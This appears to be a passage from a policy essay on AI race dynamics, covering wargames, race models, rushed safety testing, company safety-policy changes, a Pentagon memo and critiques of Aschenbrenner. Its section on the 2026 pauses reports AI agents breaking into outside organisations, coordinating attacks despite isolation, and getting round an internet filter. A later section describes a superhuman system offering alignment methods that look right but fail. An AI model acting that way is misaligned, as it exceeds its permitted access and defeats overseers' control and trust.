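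Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team divides its research capacity among projects and takes up to two policy actions that it invents, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either kind of decision secret. The facilitator then works out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll typically helps decide whether the system is safe.

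Most games had 8 to 12 players, but five held at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Some behaviour appeared again and again, and the rules help to explain it.

| What players often did | Rules that encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies promoted safety to governments but neglected it until late in the game | Teams have victory conditions, and safety research uses capacity that could unlock stronger AI |
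| Several teams reached the most advanced AI on the last turn | Public breakthroughs are available to every team |
| The trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing | Teams build up military and cyber power that they can use against rivals |
| At least one party broke an agreement to slow down | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply |
| Governments reacted late | Companies' progress creates new problems unless governments act first |

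In the games, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Players sometimes agreed to stop before anyone had built AGI, and those games often went better. The few agreements to slow down tended to break under pressure near the end of the game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the leading state's strong safety efforts frequently failed because a trailing state started a conflict to prevent its rival from gaining permanent dominance. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement that each state would keep its autonomy whoever won. This fits Armstrong's model, in which the runner-up's fear of losing limits how careful the leader can be. But Armstrong's model leaves out the danger of attack, since the leader always wins and is completely safe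 if its lead is large enough.

The games are weak evidence of how often any of this would happen in reality. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper mostly uses phrases such as "quite a few games" instead of counts, so readers can't tell how often the trailing side attacked. Players from Europe and the United States, who were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, often had to guess what those leaders would do. The finding that China acted at least as responsibly as the United States therefore reflects how these players imagined China.

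The game's format may also partly explain the absence of safety delays. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win, and its players suffer no real harm if they gamble and lose. Still, many of these players already worried about AI risk, and none of them chose to wait at the end, which is some evidence that concern about safety doesn't guarantee restraint in a race. The games are also useful for finding moves that a plan has overlooked, such as theft or a last-minute attack.

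### What the formal models leave out

Most of the formal models assume either a fixed trade-off between safety and speed or a fixed rate of progress on safety. In Armstrong's race, every extra precaution slows a team by the same amount. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at a rate that neither company can change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to AGI between two equal players, also fixes the rate at which they learn to make AI safe, and lists this among its limitations. These models can't be used to test Aschenbrenner's claim that a leader could learn faster by moving computing power to alignment research. If he is right, a lead is worth more than the ratio of lead to enmity implies.

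Some safety precautions would also delay a company far more than others. By Scott Alexander's figures, the safety bills of 2025 would add only a few days. Even a two-month lead would cover that delay at the highest level of enmity in Armstrong's model. The size of the lead matters much more for a precaution such as a six-month pause.

The players in these models also know the odds and act on them, whereas real officials and executives disagree about whether loss of control is likely at all. A leader that thinks its AI is already safe has no reason to use its lead to take precautions, however long the lead is, and a runner-up that thinks the same will see little danger in skipping them. A government also may not act as a single player, because its military, regulators and companies can want different things.

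The models assume that all safety work slows development, but some of it also makes a better product. In *LessWrong*'s discussion *ai arms race*, a reader of Armstrong's paper argues that developers will have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. Suppose the model is changed so that the first 0.4 of precautions doesn't slow development, because the product wouldn't work well without them. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.9, the leader could then choose safety of 0.7 instead of 0.33 without being overtaken, however much the runner-up wanted to win, because the runner-up would gain no speed by going below 0.4.

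That result assumes that the precautions customers pay for also prevent disasters. Some probably do, since a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful and easier to control. But customers may not notice any benefit from a check for whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims, so a company under pressure from a rival would still have a reason to skip it.

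## Testing and caution under competitive pressure

The race models assume that people with a close rival will take more risks to win. This assumption is hard to check for AI because nobody can see how carefully a company would have tested the same model without competitors. Two economists have come close to making that comparison in biology.

### What races did to research in biology

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that takes extra time to be careful may lose that credit to a faster one. Researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore measure the quality of a team's work separately from the importance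 of the protein.

Their main sample contained 20,434 structures. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. About 6% of the less important structures, those near the bottom by predicted citations (the 10th percentile), were in a race between teams. The likelihood was 3.8 percentage points higher for the important structures near the top (the 90th percentile).

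| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant structures, ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months shorter for important ones | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same comparison, after subtracting the difference found among less competitive groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Survey of biologists told that a rival was likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

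The difference in quality shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, to account for the possibility that important proteins might be harder to work on. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that were supposed to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had less to gain from being first. Their work was about as good as ordinary laboratories' work on unimportant proteins and clearly better on important ones. The second row of the table uses these groups to remove the effect of difficulty, and Hill and Stein consider its quality figure a conservative estimate of the effect of competition.

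In the survey, 309 structural biologists were randomly assigned to imagine either a less than 10% chance or a more than 90% chance that another team was working on a very similar project. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most other fields. Fewer than a tenth of the scientists contacted for the larger survey completed it, and both surveys asked about imaginary projects. But because of the random assignment, differences between the projects are unlikely to explain the result.

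The biologists who expected a rival cut their time by about a third but said they would still do nearly all of the six listed checks. They reduced the most demanding ones, such as repeating key experiments, by 5% to 10%. An AI company could likewise rush while still running every test in its published policy.

Hill and Stein studied competition between laboratories, where the loser lost credit rather than a war. Their result is therefore better evidence about competition between companies than between countries. They expect haste to lower quality more when good work comes from steady effort than when it depends on lucky breakthroughs. Testing AI models depends more on steady effort than finding new ways to align them does.

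Mistakes in biology were also repairable. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, although Hill and Stein estimate that the repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can often fix a model too, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The structural-genomics groups show that public funding can support careful work when nobody is rewarded for finishing first. The Project, Aschenbrenner's proposed government AGI project, would have no American competitor, but its staff would be under pressure similar to that in an ordinary laboratory if they were told to beat China.

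### Shorter tests at AI companies

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, whereas GPT-4 testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing.

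Both reports relied partly on unnamed sources. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. A week of automated tests may cover more than a week of manual ones did in 2022, but automation can't speed up some work, such as a tester's search for a danger nobody has thought of. The Financial Times linked the shorter tests to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, all of them American.

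Anthropic has had its own difficulties with the timing of tests. In its record of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that the extra days improved the quality of the evaluations. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The longer interval gives staff more time for each round, but a model may change more between rounds.

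Some tests take so long that their results are out of date when they arrive. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. In its announcement of the new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This can happen even if a company doesn't shorten its tests, as long as it keeps releasing models faster than researchers can study them.

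### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for finding and controlling severe risks from its models. In April 2025 the company added a provision for cases in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may then adjust its own requirements, but only if it:

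- rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keeps its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

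The third condition is meant to stop developers from using a rival's recklessness as an excuse. But a developer that considers only its own addition to existing risk may find it small, and the next developer can reason the same way. If four companies in turn each accept a 10% increase in overall risk as too small to matter, together they raise the risk by 46%. OpenAI does not say in its summary how large an increase would count as meaningful.

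Anthropic has had its own exception since 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then also press the US government to regulate.

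Both companies' clauses apply to any developer, American or Chinese. American companies are more likely to trigger them, since they build the most advanced models. The clauses are evidence that the companies expected competition to make their safety policies harder to follow, but not that either company has used one to release a model.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February, removed that language. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, say Anthropic will now adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead.

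Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also lacked good evidence that the risk was high. The second was that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. The third was that one company could not meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

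In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund treat this as the company's main justification. It closely resembles the argument for an American lead, with a company in place of a country.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says he was mainly correcting flaws in the old design, and that the prospects for regulation had already been poor for some time. The old policy implied that Anthropic would need defences against state-backed attackers once its models reached certain abilities, which its leaders thought could well happen within two years. He saw no plausible way to build those defences in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something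 with a similar effect.

Karnofsky does not think such a pause would help unless the rest of the industry paused too, which he considers implausible. He expects that without convincing evidence of danger, others would see it as crying wolf. He allows that pausing to raise the alarm might one day be Anthropic's best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance. So even on his account, competition limits what the company can usefully promise.

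Staff also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so meant very expensive safeguards or a halt. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required subjective judgments. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a higher one. The timing illustrates why outsiders find it hard to tell whether such a change corrects the policy or gives in to competitive pressure. It doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold for convenience, and the company did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

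Critics have focused on trust. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, though he points out that the company could always revise the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

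Williams and Freund were also critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They worry, though, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

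The company kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a comparable cost. After Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, so competition can also spread precautions. But most of these precautions, unlike a pause of several years, let a company keep pace with its rivals.

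The national race affected the decision mainly through politics. Anthropic says that Washington's focus on competitiveness made common rules less likely, and without them a company that delays out of caution loses ground to competitors that don't. But the February announcement does not mention Chinese companies, and most of Anthropic's reasons would apply even if all its competitors were American.

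### An official text that puts speed first

The clearest official statement that speed matters more than caution is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, whose department now calls itself the Department of War. He describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

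Hegseth does not define "alignment". He may mean the danger that an AI system pursues aims of its own, or only that a model sometimes misunderstands its instructions. Either way, he wants officials to accept some risk that the systems will misbehave. He gives no estimate of either risk, so readers can't tell how he compared them.

The memorandum also changes how the department tests and buys AI:

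- It lists rules on testing, evaluation and certification among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding.
- A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not set by statute.
- The department should be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for buying them.
- Officials have 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to contracts for AI services, so that suppliers' own usage policies don't limit lawful military work.

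Thirty days may be too short to find serious problems. If the tester who spoke to the Financial Times was right about GPT-4, some of its dangerous abilities would have been discovered only after the military had begun using it. The companies' own tests before release would reduce this danger, but commercial competition puts those tests under pressure.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by the technology's reliability. That is mostly fair, since the flagship projects have to report how quickly they deploy. But Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", which should reveal some failures. Field experiments can also find faults that laboratory tests miss, provided commanders report them and are allowed to stop using a faulty system.

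This is direct evidence that national rivalry can make a government less cautious. Hegseth justifies the policy by the need to stay ahead of America's adversaries and tells staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for military programme managers, calls the memorandum an unambiguous mandate for wartime speed. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* uses the memorandum as one of four documents to define the administration's AI strategy.

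However, the memorandum is about how the military uses AI. It does not tell companies to train stronger models or release them sooner. The Pentagon could pressure them indirectly, since a supplier that restricts military uses may lose contracts, but its 30-day period starts only when a company has released a model.

The June order on official review of frontier models affects their release more directly, and the pressure to hurry in that case came partly from the market. The companies that objected to a 90-day review could cite the race with China as a reason not to delay, but they would also have lost sales if the government had held up their models.

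### The pauses of August and September 2026

Last summer, two leading American companies did slow down. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

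Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Its policy no longer implied that it would pause when its safeguards fell short, but it had clarified in April that it could still choose to do so. Its earlier pledge to pause depended on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, whereas these pauses followed breaches that the company could see had happened.

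OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

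These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition always prevents a company from slowing down alone. OpenAI accepted a delay to a major product, and some competitors did not wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with limited access at first.

America's lead over China was large enough for OpenAI to pause for two weeks in August without much danger that a Chinese company would overtake it. The shortest Chinese lag in Epoch AI's estimates was four months, about eight times as long as the pause. Anthropic and Google were more likely to overtake OpenAI, because their models were much closer to its own.

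But the lead does not explain why the companies paused when they did. American companies had been ahead for years, and the pauses came within weeks of the breaches. OpenAI also said in September that it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition based on safety rather than on the lead over China. The breaches seem to have forced the companies to pause, though the lead may have made the pauses easier to accept.

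Advocates of a lead hope for more than this. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay is meant to come before something goes wrong. In August, by contrast, two companies spent several weeks repairing failures that had already affected other organisations, and both soon released new models. The September pause could have been a greater sacrifice because OpenAI set no end date.

### How much of the pressure comes from the national race

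If the United States stopped trying to beat China, OpenAI would still have a reason to shorten tests, because it would still compete with Google and Anthropic for customers and investors. Companies would probably also still want clauses that let them respond to a reckless competitor. If the American companies stopped competing with each other but Washington kept seeking a lead, most of that pressure would disappear, but Hegseth would still have his reasons for hurrying.

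Most of the documented pressure on AI companies therefore seems to come from the market. The national race directly causes much of the Pentagon's haste, and it probably makes the commercial pressure worse by discouraging rules that would let all the companies slow down together. It is hard to say how much worse, because companies would oppose costly rules even without a Chinese rival, and some American politicians would oppose them on principle.

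At present, a lead over China does little to protect an American company from the competitors most likely to overtake it. That could change if Chinese companies caught up. OpenAI or Anthropic might then cut tests because of a Chinese release, as Anthropic predicts, and a wider American lead would relieve some of that pressure.

Aschenbrenner's merger would end the competition between those companies, so the evidence from them supports that part of his plan. But he expects the laboratories to work with the Defense Department much as its contractors do, and the department has told its staff to treat testing rules as possible obstacles. Hegseth also credits competition between small teams for America's lead in commercial AI and wants more of it inside the department. Under Hegseth's rules, a merged project could have several teams racing each other again, with fewer outsiders able to check their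 work.

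## Objections to the 2024 forecast "Situational Awareness"

Arguments about whether to merge the laboratories or race China matter only if the government has a choice, and Aschenbrenner thinks it has very little. One heading in Situational Awareness reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He leaves open when the government will act, which allies will join and whether officials will run the project competently. He would like officials to start early, because a couple of years would give them time to tighten security and build a merged laboratory that works. If the government stepped in at the last minute, it would probably find that China had already stolen the model weights.

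"Situational Awareness" uses the COVID-19 pandemic as its main precedent, noting that New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows in late February 2020, weeks before the country shut down. It predicts that the response to AI will follow a similar course. Scientists and executives will gradually agree that AGI is near, something frightening will happen, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own, and officials will start asking whether they need a Manhattan Project.

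The national security agencies would very likely get involved if a company were about to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner says most of his friends in San Francisco found this obvious once they thought about it. But the government could be heavily involved without merging laboratories or requiring a secure site, as his own comparison with Boeing suggests.

Aschenbrenner also expects officials to act because they won't let a chief executive command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison useful here because both technologies let a single person make a decision that harms millions. But an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, a power that some members of Congress want to limit and that makes most Americans uncomfortable, so moving superintelligence from a company to the government would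 not by itself keep it out of one person's hands. Aschenbrenner relies on courts, laws and generals who would refuse illegal orders, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

In a blog post also called *Situational Awareness*, Scott Aaronson, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, described the essay as one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought the essay's assumptions about AGI by 2027 needed more scrutiny. Critics within AI safety have mostly accepted that superintelligence might come soon but objected to what Aschenbrenner wants to do about it.

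### Whether the forecast helps cause what it predicts

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted six weeks after the essay came out, Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin (2024), rejected the claim that the essay was merely descriptive. He called it performative, arguing that if Aschenbrenner persuades influential people that AI is a struggle for national survival, they will act as if it were one, making the dangerous world he describes more likely.

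Futerman draws on securitisation theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. According to the theory, a danger becomes a security issue only when somebody with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts the claim. The audience will then tolerate measures it would normally reject, such as detention without trial. Futerman imagines a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile from the same side of the border killed five people, an attack on the launch site would seem quite possible.

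Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner's essay is a clear case of national securitisation, which presents an issue as a threat to the nation that justifies extraordinary measures. Macrosecuritisation instead presents it as a threat to all humanity that calls for joint restraint. He counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he finds only one that unambiguously refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China. Word counts are weak evidence of what an author believes, and Aschenbrenner does treat loss of control as a serious danger, but they are better evidence of what a hurried official would remember from the essay.

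Futerman's most useful argument is against Aschenbrenner's plan for officials to win a lead and then give up some of it for safety. To get the project, its advocates first have to convince Washington that supremacy in AI is a matter of survival, and they would later have to convince the same people that the country can spare several months of its lead. Futerman doubts that officials could change their minds so easily, because national security agencies have a history of believing they are in a race when they aren't.

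He also argued that Aschenbrenner's forecast would shorten timelines. In his view, AGI might cost so much that only a government that saw it as a matter of survival would pay for it. Without that fear, states could agree to a pause and lose little, since they would only be giving up a huge expense. Later spending has undermined this argument. Private companies now spend more each year than Apollo did at its peak, without The Project. If the essay shortened timelines, it can't have done so mainly by securing government funding.

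### What Sears found about threats to humanity

Futerman's historical evidence comes from the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, who defended his doctorate at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). Sears's dissertation examines why states so often fail to act against dangers to the whole of humanity. According to its abstract, which appears in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world authority can speak for humanity, so the great powers decide together whether to treat a danger as everyone's problem, a step called macrosecuritisation. If they agree to do so, they can take extraordinary action. If they fear each other more than the danger, each protects its own power and macrosecuritisation fails.

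Sears names three things that influence which fear wins:

- how stable the balance of power is;
- which domestic groups have the power and interest to persuade the government;
- what political leaders believe about the threats.

He examined three cases closely: international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. Futerman lists ten cases from the dissertation and counts four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. The other six are early atomic control, the later campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) also studies nuclear weapons and climate change, and likewise blames a political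 system organised around states.

The pattern fits Futerman's argument, but it doesn't show that a national-security story causes the failure. The great powers might tell such stories because they are already rivals. On Sears's account, the balance of power partly determines which story prevails, and an essay can do little to change that balance. Aschenbrenner could therefore reply that he is describing the rivalry, not causing it. He could add that the US government was bound to notice AI's military value, and that it is better to prepare officials than to let them panic.

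Sears leaves more room for persuasion than that, since leaders' beliefs and domestic groups also matter. Futerman points out that scientists helped get action on the ozone hole and nuclear winter. He adds that the AI safety community, which includes civil servants and the heads of research institutes, is better funded and more focused than the atomic scientists were when they began campaigning for international control. Most of those scientists began campaigning only after the Manhattan Project ended, when they had lost much of their influence.

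The forecast has come true only in part. Gibbons finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout official rhetoric, and quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But the government has not started an AGI megaproject, so if the essay was a self-fulfilling prophecy, it has so far affected official rhetoric more than spending.

### How well the historical cases fit AI

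Atomic energy is the closest precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of it under the Baruch Plan. Futerman says the plan failed partly because the Americans already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up building one until they gave theirs up. Negotiating over AI should be easier because nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to surrender an existing advantage, though this opportunity may not last. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article on the bomb, treats it as a cautionary tale of how states adopt a dangerous technology and become locked into it.

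The successful agreements to restrict biological weapons and ozone-depleting gases offer limited encouragement for restraining AI. American officials saw little military use for biological weapons by the time the superpowers agreed to ban them, and the Soviet Union signed the convention and then cheated on a huge scale. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the ozone-depleting gases. AI is more valuable than either to armies and the companies that sell it, so states would give up far more by restraining it.

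AI also differs from nuclear weapons because it might act against its owner, so a country that won the race to superintelligence might control nothing. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason for restraint. Whether they believe it is therefore the most important of Sears's three conditions for AI. It is also the hardest to predict from past cases, because the danger in those cases was of a different kind.

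His own study of AI is the least conclusive of the three. He defended the dissertation a month before ChatGPT came out, so it covers a period in which few politicians had thought about AGI. It provides no evidence of how governments react once the danger is visible.

The two kinds of securitisation also seem to coexist more easily than Futerman suggests. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls. National fear can even motivate restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that great powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, groups the paper with Aschenbrenner's essay as a sweeping claim about AI and military power.

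Declaring an emergency on behalf of all humanity is also risky, because it could justify almost any use of power. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's approach would protect humanity or globalise power. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends ordinary risk management over declaring a national or a global emergency. Futerman accepts that many useful measures, including better cybersecurity, don't require an emergency, though he thinks successful macrosecuritisation would probably be safer in the long run.

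### Races that people wrongly believed in

Aschenbrenner's critics also argue that talk of a race does harm even if there isn't one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made this case in 2018 in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguish the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Rhetoric alone can start a race, make countries less willing to talk to each other, and make hard questions about how to use AI look like obstacles.

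In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to the United States and China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He thinks the two countries compete over AI, but finds little evidence that China is racing for a superintelligence that would give it lasting dominance. Ordinary competition over products and military equipment leaves time for testing, which countries would be less willing to take if they thought a month's delay could let a rival gain permanent dominance.

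Haydn Belfield, another Cambridge researcher, wrote in 2022 about two thoughtful men who had made this mistake. One was Leo Szilárd, who helped persuade the American government to work on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but the Americans didn't know this and kept racing. By late 1944 captured documents showed how little the Germans had achieved, but the project continued, and the first test came more than two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience after learning there was no German bomb.

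Belfield's other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND around 1960, when many American officials believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked urgently to close that gap, but new intelligence in 1961 indicated that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about forty.

Szilárd had good reason to act in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission, Germany had excellent physicists, and he had no way to find out what they were doing. If a rival might be close to a decisive weapon, preparing for the worst can be sensible even if the rival turns out to be far behind. Aschenbrenner could say the same about China, but this defence works only while the uncertainty lasts. The leaders of the Manhattan Project continued even after they learned that Germany had dropped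 out of the race.

American officials can follow China's AI industry more easily than Szilárd could follow German physics. Chinese laboratories publish methods and release models, companies report what they spend, and large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. A secret state programme might escape notice, but it would have to compete for the chips that Chinese companies already struggle to get. Someone who wanted to avoid Ellsberg's mistake could therefore state in advance which findings about China would be evidence of a race, and slow down if those findings didn't appear.

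### Whether a treaty is as hopeless as he says

Aschenbrenner rules out an early treaty because either side could rush to build superintelligence and win. He also points to the poor record of climate treaties, which he thinks should have been much easier. Futerman objects that Aschenbrenner treats a pause as obviously wrong without properly arguing the point. He also reads the reasoning as circular, because Aschenbrenner holds that a pause is impossible due to the race and that the race is necessary because a pause is impossible.

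Futerman then argues from Aschenbrenner's own premise that superintelligence can defeat a nuclear deterrent. If it can, a nuclear power that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a strong reason to attack first. The United States could avoid this danger only by defeating China's deterrent before China noticed the project, which seems unlikely if the project needs a trillion-dollar cluster. America has no need to hurry if China doesn't understand what is at stake, but if China does understand, it may prefer to attack or bargain rather than wait to lose. Futerman thinks this fear could lead both countries to give up the race and monitor each other's data centres for secret projects.

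Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. He finds Aschenbrenner's picture of the government odd because it has officials understand AI well enough to spend trillions on it and manage its dangers, yet still gamble the country's existence on it. He would rather they led an alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI until researchers know far more. As a first step, governments could restrict frontier development to a few monitored computing clusters, with the same rules for every signatory and no exemptions for governments. That would allow a later shutdown without requiring everyone to agree on one now.

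Bensinger argues that a ban is also the simpler task. Governments often prohibit things and copy each other's laws, whereas The Project would need a large bureaucracy to solve scientific problems that nobody yet understands, in the right order and within a few years.

A ban would still have to last while chips and algorithms kept improving. The computing power needed for dangerous AI would fall each year, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. A brief loss of political will in one major country could undo a decade of restraint. Advocates of a treaty also have to say who would run the inspections, who would pay, and what would happen when Washington and Beijing disagreed. The Baruch Plan had answers to some of these questions and still failed, though drafting and negotiating it took about a year, which shows that governments can move quickly.

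Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed "Situational Awareness" at length in June 2024, was more hopeful than Aschenbrenner about cooperation. He worried that publishing the essay could itself alarm every government and create the crisis it was meant to prepare for. But he also wrote that if China were certain to rush ahead without precautions, no reasonable options would remain.

### Solving alignment during an intelligence explosion

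Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can adapt present techniques to align systems somewhat smarter than people, then use those systems to automate the rest of the alignment research during the intelligence explosion. He doesn't claim that anyone knows how to align superintelligence, and he describes "muddling through" as "in some sense a terrible plan", though it may be the only one available.

Mowshowitz showed Aschenbrenner a draft of his review and found that they agreed more than he had expected. Both think that pushing ahead without solving alignment means everyone loses. Mowshowitz said he would be thrilled with a plan that had a 90% chance of solving alignment and the problems that follow it. He would accept substantially lower odds, but he didn't believe Aschenbrenner's plan came close.

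One objection is that people may be unable to check alignment research done by AI systems. If it is much easier to recognise a good alignment method than to invent one, people can let AI systems produce ideas and keep those that work. Mowshowitz doubts that checking is easier in the cases that matter most. A system smarter than its supervisors could offer them a method that looks right and fails only when they depend on it. A few extra months would not help supervisors who can't tell good methods from bad ones.

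He also thinks alignment in the usual sense would not be enough. Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, owners who handed more decisions to their systems would outcompete those who didn't, and people could gradually lose control. The lead over China that Aschenbrenner advocates would do little about this kind of competition inside the United States.

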